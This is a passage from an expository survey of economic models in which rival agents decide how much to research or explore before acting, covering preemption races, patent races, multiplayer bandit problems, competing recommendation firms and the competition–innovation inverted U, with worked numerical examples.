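Bai illustrates this with a two-period game. A player gains 1 for success and loses 1 for failure, 0.7 for coming second and 0.5 for a tie. A player can also pay 0.025 for one signal, which reveals a good state 60% of the time and a bad state 80% of the time. With these numbers, a player should buy the signal if its prior probability of a good state is between about 4% and 97% when the rival declines, 14% and 83% when the rival takes the risky action at once, and 6% and 59% when the rival also buys a signal. The player should decline at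 once if its prior is below the range, and take the risky action at once if its prior is above it.

In the full game, a lone player learns until its confidence reaches a fixed level and then acts. Two players can't both do this, because if one knew when its rival would act, it could act just before then, losing almost no information and making sure it moves first. In equilibrium, players who learn must therefore stop at random times.

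Each player acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting now and learning a little longer. Let D be what a player loses by coming second in a good state, and let f be the rate at which the rival takes the risky action in that state. If coming second makes no difference in a bad state, the condition is

c + p·f·D = (1 − p)·b·B

The right-hand side is the benefit of learning for another moment, which comes from the chance that a breakdown will save the player from a loss. The left-hand side contains the fee and the expected loss from falling into second place. This is like the stopping rule for a single agent, except that the rival determines the hazard.

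At the start, a rival that is learning acts only after a breakthrough, so f equals a. Suppose G and B are both 100, a and b are still 1 and 1.5, and the player who comes second in a good state keeps 40, so D is 60. Even if information is free, both players can start by learning only if p is below 71%. Above that, the danger of coming second outweighs the expected benefit of learning. A lone player with free information would learn until it was certain. With ten players, the limit would be 22%, because any of nine rivals could have a breakthrough.

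When the fee is small and b is less than twice a, Bai finds the following equilibria:

| Prior that the state is good | What each player does |
|---|---|
| Very low | Declines at once |
| Low | Chooses at random between declining at once and learning |
| Intermediate | Learns, then acts at a random time if it hears nothing |
| Above the level at which a lone player would break even without learning | May choose at random between acting and declining at once |
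| Above the level at which players who tie would break even | May act at once |

Some of these ranges overlap, so at the same prior the players may both learn or both skip learning. Which happens can depend on what each expects the other to do. Learning is safer if the rival is likely to keep learning. At low priors the effect is the opposite, because the prize justifies learning only if the rival stays out.

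Bai argues that players may act or decline at time zero without learning, even if the fee is zero. If the rival might act immediately, a player that delays even for an instant gives up its chance of a tie and learns almost nothing in that instant. Undercutting can't go any further, because nobody can move before time zero. Waiting for information therefore risks losing first place even when the information is free. The venture at a prior of 0.8 is an example, and Bai's formula for the prior above which both players may act at time zero gives the same two thirds for the venture's payoffs.

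But a delay that isn't worthwhile for an instant's learning may be worthwhile if the player learns for longer. Suppose the agent that comes second in a good venture keeps 40 and agents that tie get 70 each. Under Bai's formula, both agents can then act immediately at any prior above 59%. At a prior of 0.7, doing so gives each agent 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 100 = 19. An agent that let its rival go first and used the free test would get 0.7 × 40 = 28, so it wouldn't act immediately.

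The equilibrium in which players randomly act or decline has a similar problem. At a prior of 0.6 in the original venture, two agents that can't test would each act two thirds of the time and have an expected payoff of zero. If one of them could test for free, its expected payoff would be 20, because its rival would decline a third of the time and leave it the whole prize. With free and reliable information, skipping research is an equilibrium only if coming second is bad enough and the rival is likely enough to act.

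### Publishing before an idea is ready

An agent may also stop its research early when it knows it has found something valuable. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who have breakthroughs in private and must decide how long to develop them before publishing. Developing an idea makes it more valuable, but whoever publishes second gets nothing, and neither knows whether the other is already working on an idea.

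Charles Darwin had this problem. As *Researcher's Dilemma* recounts, he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace in 1856 and was torn between finishing a complete account of natural selection and quickly publishing a summary. In 1858 another parcel from Wallace convinced him that he might lose priority, so he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages. The Linnean Society heard both men's papers that July.

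In the model, a researcher compares how fast an idea is gaining value with how often the rival has breakthroughs. Suppose an idea reaches 1 − e^(−m) of its full value after m years of work, so most of the improvement comes early. If the rival is equally able and has breakthroughs at a constant rate λ, the researcher should publish when the idea's proportional growth rate has fallen to the discount rate plus λ. With a discount rate of 5% a year, a researcher without a rival would publish after about 3 years, at 95% of the idea's full value. With a rival, the researcher would publish after about a year, at 65%, if λ is 0.5 per year, and after less than five months, at 33%, if λ is 2.

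Making researchers better at having ideas can therefore lower the quality of what they publish. Making them better at developing ideas raises it, because each month of work then adds more value for the same risk of being beaten. When the two researchers differ in ability, the more able one spends longer developing its ideas. If its advantage is more frequent breakthroughs, it waits longer because its less inventive rival is less likely to beat it.

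Secrecy in this model also protects some research. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each firm knows that its rival is ready to move, so each tries to move before the other until going first has no advantage left. A researcher who doesn't know whether its rival has had a breakthrough is under less pressure to move early, so it keeps some of the gain from waiting.

### When a rival's silence is bad news

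A rival that has not acted may be about to, or it may have discovered that the project is worthless and quietly given up. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021) show in *Negative results in science* that this uncertainty can make a player learn for longer.

In one model, two players consider investing in a project at a cost of I. If the project is good, it pays 1 to the first player to invest. Otherwise, it pays nothing. Both players can research the project for free. If it is bad, each player's research produces a failure at a random time, and a player that finds one gives up. If it is good, research never produces a failure, so a player becomes more confident the longer it goes without one. Each player always sees its rival invest, but may not see its rival give up.

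Suppose the prior is 50%, I is 0.7, and failures in a bad project arrive at a rate of 0.8 per year. A player needs to be 70% confident to break even. If it can't see its rival's failures, it reaches this level after about 1.06 years without a failure of its own. Suppose both players plan to invest on that date. If the project is good, both will try to invest and each will win half the time. If it is bad, the rival has probably given up already, which makes winning more likely. A player that wins should therefore lower its confidence to 60%, at which the investment loses money on average. Economists call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

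To make up for the curse, the players gather more evidence before investing. Each picks a random investment date after 1.06 years, and half the planned dates fall after about 1.7 years. If players could always see each other's failures, there would be no curse, they would learn twice as fast, and both would try to invest after about half a year.

Faster learning explains only part of this difference. Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider players who see each other's failures but find them half as often, so each player gets as much information as when failures are secret. Those players invest at 1.06 years. Players with secret failures invest later, and only the winner's curse can explain the extra delay.

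However, the research is longer only in comparison with a race in which failures are visible. With a discount rate of 5% a year, a player with no rival would keep learning for about 4.6 years, invest when it was 98% confident, and invest in about 2.5% of bad projects. With two players, one or the other invests in 43% of bad projects, whether or not failures are visible. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that each player's expected profit is zero in both cases, because fear of losing the race makes the players invest as soon as they expect to break even.

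The winner's curse therefore offsets some of the pressure from competition but leaves most of it in place. The curse also depends on research turning up failures. If research produced only conclusive good news, a rival's silence would usually mean that the rival had found nothing yet. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) note in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, the later version of the paper, that a model of this kind has no winner's curse. In that model, making news public can lead to longer experimentation.

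### What decides how much rivals learn

Players learn for longer when they can't see a rival give up, but they have more reason to hurry when they can't see a rival act, because the prize may disappear without warning. Bai says this need to hurry is why players in that model tend to learn less than those in the winner's-curse model, who always see an investment. In an extension where the players see every action, Bai finds that learning can survive. A player then declines after seeing its rival decline, unless it has already had a breakthrough, and continues as a lone player would after seeing its rival take the risky action.

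Visibility also lets the players respond to each other, which is why Weeds's firms can hold back together. Each knows that its rival would react at once, so neither expects much of a head start. The agents in the venture example cannot react in this way, because each learns of the other's move only after choosing its own.

One firm may be more secretive than its rival. In the 2025 version of the winner's-curse paper, a firm that reveals its failures less often than its rival has an advantage, because it learns more from the rival's failures than the rival learns from the firm's. It can wait longer without much fear of losing, and it makes a profit that disappears when both firms are equally open.

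A smaller gap between first and second place gives agents more reason to test before they invest. Suppose the agent that comes second in a good venture gets part of the prize, and a tie pays each agent the average of the first- and second-place amounts. At a prior of 0.8, both agents go back to testing once second place gets more than half the prize. In the 2025 model, where a beaten firm receives a payment if the project is good, a payment of 0.2 raises the confidence firms need before they invest from 70% to 87.5%.

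If coming second is worse than declining, players may give up instead of rushing. Bai considers a version in which a player that comes second loses money even in a good state. Suppose the first player gains 100 in a good state, the second loses 50, and a breakthrough arrives at a rate of 1 per year. In one equilibrium, each player learns for at most 1.1 years and then declines if it has had no breakthrough. By then, if the state is good, the rival has probably had its own breakthrough and acted on it, so proof that the state is good is no longer worth having.

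In Bai's model, adding rivals has a similar effect to widening the gap between first and second prize. As the number of players grows, the highest prior at which they can all start by learning falls towards zero, unless that gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rivals.

Rivals also behave differently when they can undo their actions. Suppose an agent can withdraw from a bad venture after losing only 10. Acting before testing is then better at any prior above about 17%. At a prior of 0.6, both agents enter at once and find out afterwards whether the venture is good. Each has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26, compared with 30 if both had tested first. Rivalry therefore leads them to do their research after acting, which lowers each agent's expected payoff by only 4. When the loss is 100 and the prior is 0.8, rivalry lowers it by 20, and whatever the agents learn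 comes too late to help.

However, moving first may not secure an advantage if the move is easy to undo. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, as Steg explains, the first firm can keep the second out for a time because its adoption is irreversible, so the second must decide whether to enter against a competitor that won't leave. If the first firm could easily withdraw, the second might enter anyway and try to drive it out, and the first would gain less by moving early.

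## Repeated learning alongside a competitor

In the contests so far, an agent did its research and then acted once. Many agents choose repeatedly and learn from each result, like the commuter trying a new road. A rival can discourage such learning even if it can't take anything from the agent, because the rival can watch and copy what the agent does.

### The bandit problem and the Gittins index

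In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how rewarding each one is. Each choice earns a payoff and gives the agent some evidence about that option, so the agent has to balance exploration against exploitation.

The simplest version has two options. In each round, the sure option gives a reward of 1 with a known probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is worth p on average. The uncertain option gives the same rewards, but the agent doesn't know its success rate. Suppose the agent considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The uncertain option is then worth 0.5 on average. One success raises the agent's estimate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

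An agent that cared only about the current round would take the sure option whenever it yielded more than 0.5. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a sure option that yields 0.65, taking the sure option forever is worth 0.65/(1 − 0.9) = 6.5. The agent could instead take the uncertain option until its first failure, then the sure option forever. With each round weighted by its discount, it would spend an average of 2.56 rounds on the uncertain option and earn 1.73 from them. The sure option would have yielded 1.66 over the same rounds, so this plan is worth about 0.07 more, or 6.57.

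That plan earns about 0.68 per round while it lasts, so it beats any sure option that yields less. A plan that continues after a failure, provided there were enough successes first, does slightly better, and the best possible plan earns about 0.703. This is the option's Gittins index, the sure payoff per round at which a lone agent is indifferent between taking it forever and trying the uncertain option. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) traces the index to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, and credits Gittins and Jones with showing its importance in 1974. A lone agent with several uncertain options can calculate each one's index separately and always choose the option with the highest.

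The index rises with the agent's patience. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces a table from Gittins's 1979 paper that gives 0.621 for the same uncertain option at a discount factor of 0.75. At 0.9 the index is about 0.703, and at 0.99 it is about 0.870. As the discount factor approaches 1, the index approaches the highest success rate the agent considers possible, which is 1 in this case. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that when payoffs have bell-curve noise, the index for a sufficiently patient agent measures the highest plausible average payoff.

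A long horizon gives an agent reason to learn about its options. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lone agent should give up a sure reward of 0.85 per round to try an option with an expected reward of 0.5.

### A rival that copies

Brânzei and Peres give two players, Alice and Bob, the same two options. Both players choose one in every round, and each gets the full payoff even if they choose the same option. Each sees the other's choice but not the resulting payoff. A player's utility is its own total payoff plus λ times the other's. When λ is −1, only the difference between their totals matters, so the game is zero-sum. Brânzei and Peres suggest firms in a saturated market as an example.

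Let m be the uncertain option's mean payoff, g its Gittins index and β the discount factor. Brânzei and Peres prove that two zero-sum players never explore if the sure option pays more than

(mβ + g)/(1 + β)

This limit is always below g, so there are sure payoffs at which a lone agent would explore and two competitors would not.

To prove it, they give Bob a simple strategy. He takes the sure option until Alice first tries the uncertain one, takes the sure option once more, and from then on does whatever Alice did in the previous round. Let T be Alice's expected total payoff from her first trial onwards, discounted back to that round. She earns m from the trial, so the rest is worth T − m. Bob earns p in that round and p in the next. After that, he earns on average what Alice earned a round earlier, which is worth β(T − m). Alice's lead over Bob is therefore

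T − [p + βp + β(T − m)] = (1 − β)T + βm − (1 + β)p

Bob only repeats her moves, so Alice learns nothing from him and can't do better than a lone agent. If p is no higher than g, this means that T is at most g/(1 − β), and her lead is at most

g + βm − (1 + β)p

This is negative once p is above the limit, so Alice loses by exploring first. The same argument applies to Bob. If p is above g, even a lone agent wouldn't explore.

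In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a sure payoff of 0.65, suppose Alice tries the uncertain option and stays with it until it fails. She expects 6.57, and Bob expects 6.70 by copying her. Both do better than the 6.50 each would get if neither explored. In a zero-sum game, however, only the difference between their payoffs matters, and Alice expects to finish 0.13 behind Bob.

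In equilibrium, Bob never copies anything because Alice never explores. His readiness to copy is enough to deter her. If he always took the sure option, she could explore as a lone agent would and win.

### Why patience stops helping

When the players are very patient, a one-round delay barely reduces the copier's payoff. Alice gives up p − m in the first trial and gains only a one-round lead, which is worth just 1 − p even if the uncertain option turns out to be perfect. If the mean m is 0.5, that gain can't make up for the loss when p is above 0.75. A longer future makes the discovery more valuable to both players equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

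The limit of 0.75 is loose, because the uncertain option will probably not be perfect. With a uniform prior, the better of the two options pays (1 + p²)/2 on average, so a lead of one round is worth at most (1 + p²)/2 − p. Setting this equal to p − 0.5 gives the sharper limit that Brânzei and Peres derive for very patient players, 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The same reasoning also gives limits for less patient players:

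| Discount factor | A lone agent explores below | Competitors never explore above (general formula) | Competitors never explore above (sharper limit) | Competitors explore below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.607 | 0.580 | 0.538 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.585 | 0.541 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.586 | 0.556 |

The last column shows that competitors aren't completely short-sighted. Brânzei and Peres prove that both players explore at once if p is below m + βw/2, where w is the variance of the uncertain option's success rate (1/12 for a uniform prior). For very patient players, they raise this threshold to 5/9, or about 0.556.

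Alice has reason to explore because she can use her result one round before Bob can react to it. Suppose Bob stays with the sure option during that round. Alice's trial succeeds half the time, and she can then use an option worth 2/3 for that round while Bob gets p. She gains (2/3 − p)/2 on average and gives up p − 0.5 for the trial, so she breaks even at p = 5/9. After that round, she knows at least as much as Bob, so she needn't fall behind.

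A lone agent with almost unlimited patience would give up nearly any sure payoff to explore if there were some chance of a better one. With a copying rival, the largest sure payoff it would give up is somewhere between 0.556 and 0.586, not far above the 0.5 for an agent that cares only about the current round. Between 0.586 and 1, neither player ever tries the uncertain option, which is the strong form of the effect. Brânzei and Peres find a similar gap when the game has a known end. Competitors don't explore if p is above the midpoint between m and the highest possible success rate, however many rounds remain, while a lone agent explores at any p below that highest rate if the game is long enough.

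### Imitation is a different problem from haste

The danger in this model is that exploring gives useful information to an opponent. Neither player has any reason to hurry, because both options always remain available.

How much a player explores therefore depends on what the opponent can see. If Bob couldn't see Alice's choices, nothing she did would affect his payoff, and each player would explore exactly as a lone agent would. If he could see both her choices and her payoffs, exploring would give her no advantage. In that case, Brânzei and Peres point out, both players should always choose the option with the higher current mean. When he sees only her choices, he has to infer her results from what she does next, so a player may pass up a good option for a while to hide what it knows.

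A 9% chance per round of losing both options would also reduce exploration, but by acting as extra discounting. For a lone agent with a discount factor of 0.99, it would lower the limit from 0.870 to about 0.703. A copying rival lowers the limit further, to 0.585 or less, even though it removes neither option.

The two problems also call for different remedies. Hiding Alice's choices from Bob would make her explore, but assuring her that the options will remain available would not. Brânzei and Peres leave open whether a patent would help. It could, for example, bar Bob from the uncertain option for some rounds after Alice first tries it, or make him pay her a share of what he earns from it.

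Agents competing for resources may face both problems. If a mining company's test drilling shows that a region is rich, a rival can claim the neighbouring plots without paying for any drilling. Unlike Alice, however, the company can claim the plot it drilled, and keeping others out makes exploration more rewarding. It also gives the company a reason to claim quickly, which brings back the preemption problem. Few contests over resources are purely zero-sum. A company that wants profit will explore if doing so raises its own profit, even if it also raises a rival's, unless the rival can use the extra money against it.

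### When the other player's success does no harm

With λ at 0, each player cares only about its own payoff, so Bob can still copy Alice but his success no longer hurts her. Brânzei and Peres prove that at least one player will then eventually explore whenever the sure option pays less than g, as a lone agent would. In cases where zero-sum players would stop exploring, each player can now expect to earn strictly more than it would alone, because it learns from the other's choices. This result excludes equilibria that rest on threats a player wouldn't carry out. So in this model, copying stops exploration only if the copier's success hurts the agent being copied.

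Players with λ = 1 maximise their combined payoff and can agree on a plan in advance. They explore even when the sure option pays slightly more than g. At exactly g, Alice loses nothing by exploring and Bob gains by copying her, so exploring raises their combined payoff. For the uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9, the argument implies that they explore at sure payoffs up to at least 0.712, compared with 0.703 for a lone agent.

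A player can't keep its payoffs secret indefinitely, because repeatedly returning to the uncertain option reveals that the option is good. Brânzei and Peres prove that zero-sum players and players who care only about themselves therefore eventually settle on the same option. Cooperating players don't always do so, and in one unusual equilibrium, a player switches between the options forever because its partner threatens to take the worse option permanently if the switching stops.

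Economists had already studied a version, called strategic experimentation, in which players see each other's payoffs as well as their choices. Brânzei and Peres recount that Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) found two opposing effects in such games. One is free-riding, where a player does less research because it can learn from the research others do. The other is encouragement, where a player does more because its results may lead others to do further research, from which it will also learn.

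Suppose a trial costs 10 and produces a public result worth 15 to each of two agents. A lone agent would run it and gain 5. With two agents, each would rather the other ran it. If they must decide at the same time and neither can count on the other to run it, each runs it with probability 1/3 in equilibrium, so there is a 4/9 chance that nobody does.

Now suppose the result of the first trial is worth only 8 to each agent, but half the time it justifies a second trial, which costs 6 and is worth 9 to each. For a lone agent, the expected value of the first trial is 8 + 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 9.5, so it wouldn't pay 10 for it. If another agent will pay for the second trial, the expected value rises to 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 12.5, and the first trial becomes worthwhile.

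Martin Cripps, Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady (2005) showed that in a related game, players do better by taking turns than by all following the same strategy. Paul Heidhues, Rady and Philipp Strack (2015) found that in a version with separate rounds, the total number of experiments differs by at most one from the number a lone agent would choose, so each player may do much less research than it would alone. They also found that when players see only their own payoffs but can talk freely, talk can support the best plan in which all the players behave alike.

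These players aren't competing for anything, so their free-riding is weak evidence that competition suppresses research. But it does suggest that an agent that does little research when others are present may be waiting for their results, without fearing that they will take anything from it. Rival companies can sometimes also wait for each other's results, for instance when both hold claims in a region and one can see the other's drilling rig.

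### Firms that learn only from the customers they win

A competitor can also deprive an agent of evidence. An online service learns what its users like from how they respond to what it shows them, so it learns nothing from users who go elsewhere. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) analyses two firms in this position, and *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) combines that theory with simulations.

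In the theoretical model, users arrive one at a time and each chooses one of two firms. The chosen firm picks an action, such as a list of search results, and observes whether the user is satisfied. Before the first user arrives, each firm commits to an algorithm for choosing actions, aiming to attract as many users as possible. Users know both algorithms and how many users came before them, but not how those users fared.

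Suppose each firm can show a familiar page that satisfies 60% of users or a new page with a uniform prior on its satisfaction rate. Firm A uses a greedy algorithm, which always takes the action that currently looks best, so it shows the familiar page. Firm B plans to try the new page on its first user. The first user expects a 60% chance of satisfaction from A and 50% from B, and chooses A. Firm B learns nothing, so every later user faces the same choice and also goes to A. A single firm that served all the users and learned which page was better could expect to satisfy 68% of them in the long run.

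Aridor and colleagues prove this more generally for users who always choose the firm with the higher expected quality. If one firm is greedy and the other first departs from the greedy algorithm with its nth user, then every user from the nth onwards chooses the greedy firm. A firm that falls behind can't recover, because it needs new data to improve and no longer gets any. The only equilibrium is for both firms to be greedy. They may still learn from the actions they take, but they never take an action that looks worse in order to learn.

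The result holds no matter how the firms weigh future users against present ones. Even a firm with an extremely long horizon gains nothing from a plan to explore that drives away the users it needs.

If users break ties in favour of one firm even slightly more often than the other, that firm can win all but the first few users. This holds if the greedy algorithm would at some point have changed its choice in response to evidence.

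### Weaker competition restores exploration

The outcome changes if some users choose a firm at random, perhaps because they don't know the firms' reputations. A firm that explores still gets these users, so it can learn enough to overtake a competitor that doesn't explore.

Aridor and colleagues compare algorithms by their expected shortfall, which is how much worse a user does on average than with the best action. Suppose each firm is sure of at least a share ε of the users. Suppose also that, for all sufficiently large n, one algorithm's shortfall after εn/2 users is less than half the other's after n users. Then, under mild technical conditions, the first algorithm eventually wins every user who isn't choosing at random.

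This can take a long time. Suppose the better algorithm's shortfall after n users is 1/√n and the other's is 1/∛n. If 20% of users choose at random, each firm is sure of getting 10% of all users, and the condition holds only from about 512,000 users onwards. If half of all users choose at random, it holds from about 33,000. The better algorithm may take the lead sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

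A competitor can also beat a firm that explores by running the same algorithm but making the greedy choice for a fraction of its users. The competitor then learns more slowly, but each user can expect slightly better service from it, so all the users who compare the firms choose it. Having some users who choose a firm at random therefore favours exploration most clearly when firms choose among a few very different algorithms and can't make such small adjustments.

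Competition is weaker still if users respond gradually to differences in quality, so that a firm slightly behind loses only a few of them. Better algorithms then win under less demanding conditions, though typically with only a little more than half the market. If every user chooses at random, however, a firm that cares only about market share has no reason to improve. Aridor and colleagues describe the relationship between competition and algorithm quality as an inverted U, with the best algorithms appearing at intermediate levels of competition. They add that a monopolist that cared about user satisfaction would choose the best algorithm and learn faster than two firms that divide the users between them.

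Economists often explain the inverted U as a trade-off between the cost of developing better technology and the advantage it brings. Mansour and colleagues point out that in their model, a better exploration algorithm can lose even if it costs nothing to develop.

In the simulations, users know nothing about the algorithms and judge each firm by its average results with recent users. When users always choose the firm with the better reputation, the greedy algorithm often wins. A firm that explores loses some reputation and then some users, so it gets less data and falls further behind. Even with such users, the greedy algorithm isn't always the best strategy. The theoretical result depends partly on the greedy algorithm having the correct prior, which the simulated algorithms lack.

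The first firm to enter the market has a reason to choose a more advanced exploration algorithm, because it can learn while it has no competitor. A late entrant often does best with a greedy algorithm. Aridor and colleagues separate the first firm's data advantage from its reputation advantage and find that either alone gives it a significant lead. Even a small data advantage can grow into a large difference in market share.

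This model fits a contest over resources when an agent needs the contested resource to learn. Customers are one example, and income is another if the agent pays for its research out of current earnings. The model fits less well when the agent can do research without anyone's cooperation. A mining company, for example, can drill test holes without its customers' approval and without losing their business. The firms in the model also can't change their algorithms in response to each other, so a firm can't start out greedy and switch to exploring once its competitor gives up.

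Cao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, model firms that recommend content to people who use more than one of them. They compare a forward-looking algorithm, which balances exploration and exploitation, with a short-sighted one that optimizes only the next recommendation. Firms competing for users' attention explore less than a monopolist, and when users are impatient, competition also reduces what a firm gains by developing the forward-looking algorithm.

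According to *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, the forward-looking algorithm may hurt users under a monopoly but always benefits them under competition. Yet competition can weaken a firm's incentive to develop the algorithm, and competing firms can face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to invest in it.

These firms compete for a share of attention that users can reallocate at any time. The model therefore applies better to agents in continuing competition for income than to agents racing for a single plot, where the first claim ends the contest.

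## When rivalry increases research

The mining company could skip its test drilling because the law let it claim the plot without knowing what was there. Suppose instead that the plot went to the first company to prove it contained ore. The mining company could not file before drilling, and could beat its rival only by drilling faster.

### Races to make a discovery

Economists study contests of this kind as patent races, in which several firms research the same invention and only the first to succeed gets the prize. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) concluded that each firm spends less on research as the number of firms grows. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption about costs and concluded that each firm spends more.

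In both models, a firm's spending x determines its discovery rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. Extra spending brings diminishing returns, at least beyond some point. Discoveries come at random, so a firm that has searched for three years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Let V be the value of the prize on the day of the discovery, r the discount rate, and h the combined discovery rate of the firm's rivals, which is the hazard rate the firm faces.

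Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, so each expects a profit of

Vλ/(λ + h + r) − x

Lee and Wilde's firms pay x per year until somebody makes the discovery. Apart from a fixed entry cost, each expects

(Vλ − x)/(λ + h + r)

For a numerical example, suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the discount rate is 5% a year, and there is no entry cost. Spending $4 million gives a firm a discovery rate of 0.2 per year, and spending four times as much doubles the rate. If all the firms are identical, the equilibria are:

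| Number of firms | One-off spending per firm | Expected time to discovery | Yearly spending per firm | Expected time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.8 million | 46 months | $3.2 million | 67 months |
| 2 | $12.4 million | 17 months | $12.1 million | 17 months |
| 5 | $7.8 million | 8.6 months | $19.9 million | 5.4 months |
| 10 | $4.4 million | 5.7 months | $22.5 million | 2.5 months |

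A firm that pays for its research at the start has spent its whole budget even if a rival succeeds a week later. With many rivals, a larger budget does little to improve its chance of winning, so it spends less. But a lone firm spends more when its first rival appears, because it previously lost only 5% of the prize's value for each year of delay and now may lose the whole prize. In Loury's model, stronger rivals make a firm spend more as long as its own discovery rate exceeds h + r, where h is its rivals' combined discovery rate and r is the discount rate. In the example, the lone firm's discovery rate is 0.26, while h + r is only 0.05.

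A firm that pays for research by the year compares the value of winning now with the value of staying in the race. The lone firm's unfinished project is already worth $64 million, so a discovery adds $36 million. With ten firms, the value of winning is almost the same, but an unfinished project is worth only $5 million to its owner. A discovery therefore adds $95 million, which justifies much higher spending.

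Lee and Wilde's assumption suits research whose main costs are salaries and rented equipment, while Loury's suits a project that needs an expensive laboratory before work begins. In both models the discovery comes sooner when more firms compete, even if each firm spends less. Cellini and Lambertini (2004) likewise find that an industry's total investment in cutting production costs always rises with the number of firms.

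When a firm pays for research by the year, competition can speed up research that a patient firm would do slowly. At a discount rate of 1% instead of 5%, the firm without rivals spends only about $0.8 million a year and expects to take 11 years, because delay barely reduces the value of success and slow research is cheaper per unit of progress. With one rival, the firm spends $11.3 million a year.

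Loury finds that, for a given number of firms, each spends more on research than would be best for the firms as a group or for society, because it ignores how its own progress lowers the others' chances of winning.

These models show that competition doesn't always suppress research. But they require a firm to finish its invention before claiming the prize, so they leave out the option of stopping research early, which is what makes haste attractive in preemption games.

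### Innovating to escape competition

Most firms earn some profit before they innovate, so their incentive to innovate depends on how much profit an innovation would add. Competition may reduce a firm's current profit by more than it reduces the profit from a better product, which increases the firm's gain from innovating. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) base a model on this idea in *Competition and Innovation*.

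Each industry in the model has two firms. If one is a step ahead technologically, it earns a fixed profit and its competitor earns nothing. If they are level, they may collude to keep prices up, and stronger competition means less collusion and lower profits. Leaders do no research, because if one advanced, its competitor would copy its previous technology and still be only one step behind.

Firms that are level with their competitors do more research when competition is stronger, because competition lowers their current profit while a successful firm still earns the full profit of a leader. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A firm that has fallen behind does less research when competition is stronger, because catching up would only make it level with its competitor, and competition has made that position less profitable. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named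 after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms need the prospect of monopoly profits to innovate.

Suppose a leader earns 0.5 a year and a follower that does no research catches up by copying at a rate of 0.3 per year. If competition goes from full collusion to none, the model's formulas give these changes:

| | Full collusion | No collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation rate of each level firm, per year | 0.47 | 0.74 |
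| Innovation rate of a follower, per year | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Share of the time that the firms are level | 42% | 27% |

As competition increases, the industry's total rate of progress, counting catch-ups, rises from 0.785 steps a year to a peak of 0.804 and then falls to 0.790. The inverted U is shallow here because the large changes in the two kinds of firm nearly cancel out. Firms spend much of their time level when competition is low, and competition encourages research between level firms. When competition is high, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up.

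Aghion and colleagues looked for this pattern among 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by one minus the industry's average profit margin. Across 354 combinations of industry and year, innovation was highest where the margin was about 5%, close to the median, so there were many observations on both sides of the peak.

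Innovation might also affect competition, for example if a successful inventor drives others out of the market. To allow for this, the researchers used changes in competition that followed privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found a similar curve. When they replaced patents with research spending, the curve was again an inverted U, but they had much less data and the result wasn't statistically significant.

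Later work casts doubt on how general the curve is. *Innovation and competition* analyses the same data and finds a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases. Competition and innovation rose together from 1973 to 1982 and showed no relationship afterwards. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) finds a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggests that British firms were technologically closer to their competitors than American firms were, and shows that a modified version of the model can produce both patterns.

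A reanalysis by Gelman (2025), *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reproduced the inverted U with different statistical methods. The probability that the curve first rose and then fell was over 99%, but only because the analysis gave every industry a curve of the same shape. Gelman is also still concerned about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition.

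The evidence therefore only weakly supports an inverted U in every industry. It better fits the narrower claim that competition can raise or lower innovation, depending on how close firms are to their competitors. It also provides little information about haste, because a firm that patents its ideas earlier and in a less finished state may look more innovative in these data.

### Leaving a crowded resource

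An agent may also have more reason to explore if a rival is using the resource the agent already knows about. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) study this in *Competitive exploration in structured environments* by simulating two animals looking for food along a line.

Both agents start at one end, where the reward is 1 per step. A larger reward of R per step, which neither agent knows about, is at the other end, d steps away, with nothing in between. The rewards never run out, but agents at the same site split the reward there. Wolfe and Plotkin assume that R is more than 2, so half the distant reward is still better than all of the near one.

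At each step, an agent normally moves towards the best reward it has found, or stays there if it has arrived. With some probability, called its exploration rate, it moves to a random neighbouring site instead. Because this rate is fixed, an agent that explores enough to find the distant reward will also keep wandering away from it. The opportunity cost of exploration is the near reward the agent misses while travelling.

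For a given exploration rate, let A be the expected number of steps an agent spends away from the near reward, and let B be the expected number it spends at the distant one, both after discounting. A lone agent gains RB by exploring and gives up A, so exploring is worthwhile if R is greater than A/B for some exploration rate. Let R* be the smallest possible value of A/B, which is the reward ratio at which a lone agent starts to explore.

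If a rival stays at the near site, the agent gets only half the near reward there, so it gives up A/2 by exploring, but the distant reward is still all its own. It should explore if the reward ratio R is greater than R*/2, half the value at which a lone agent starts to explore. Both agents staying is therefore an equilibrium only if R is at most R*/2.

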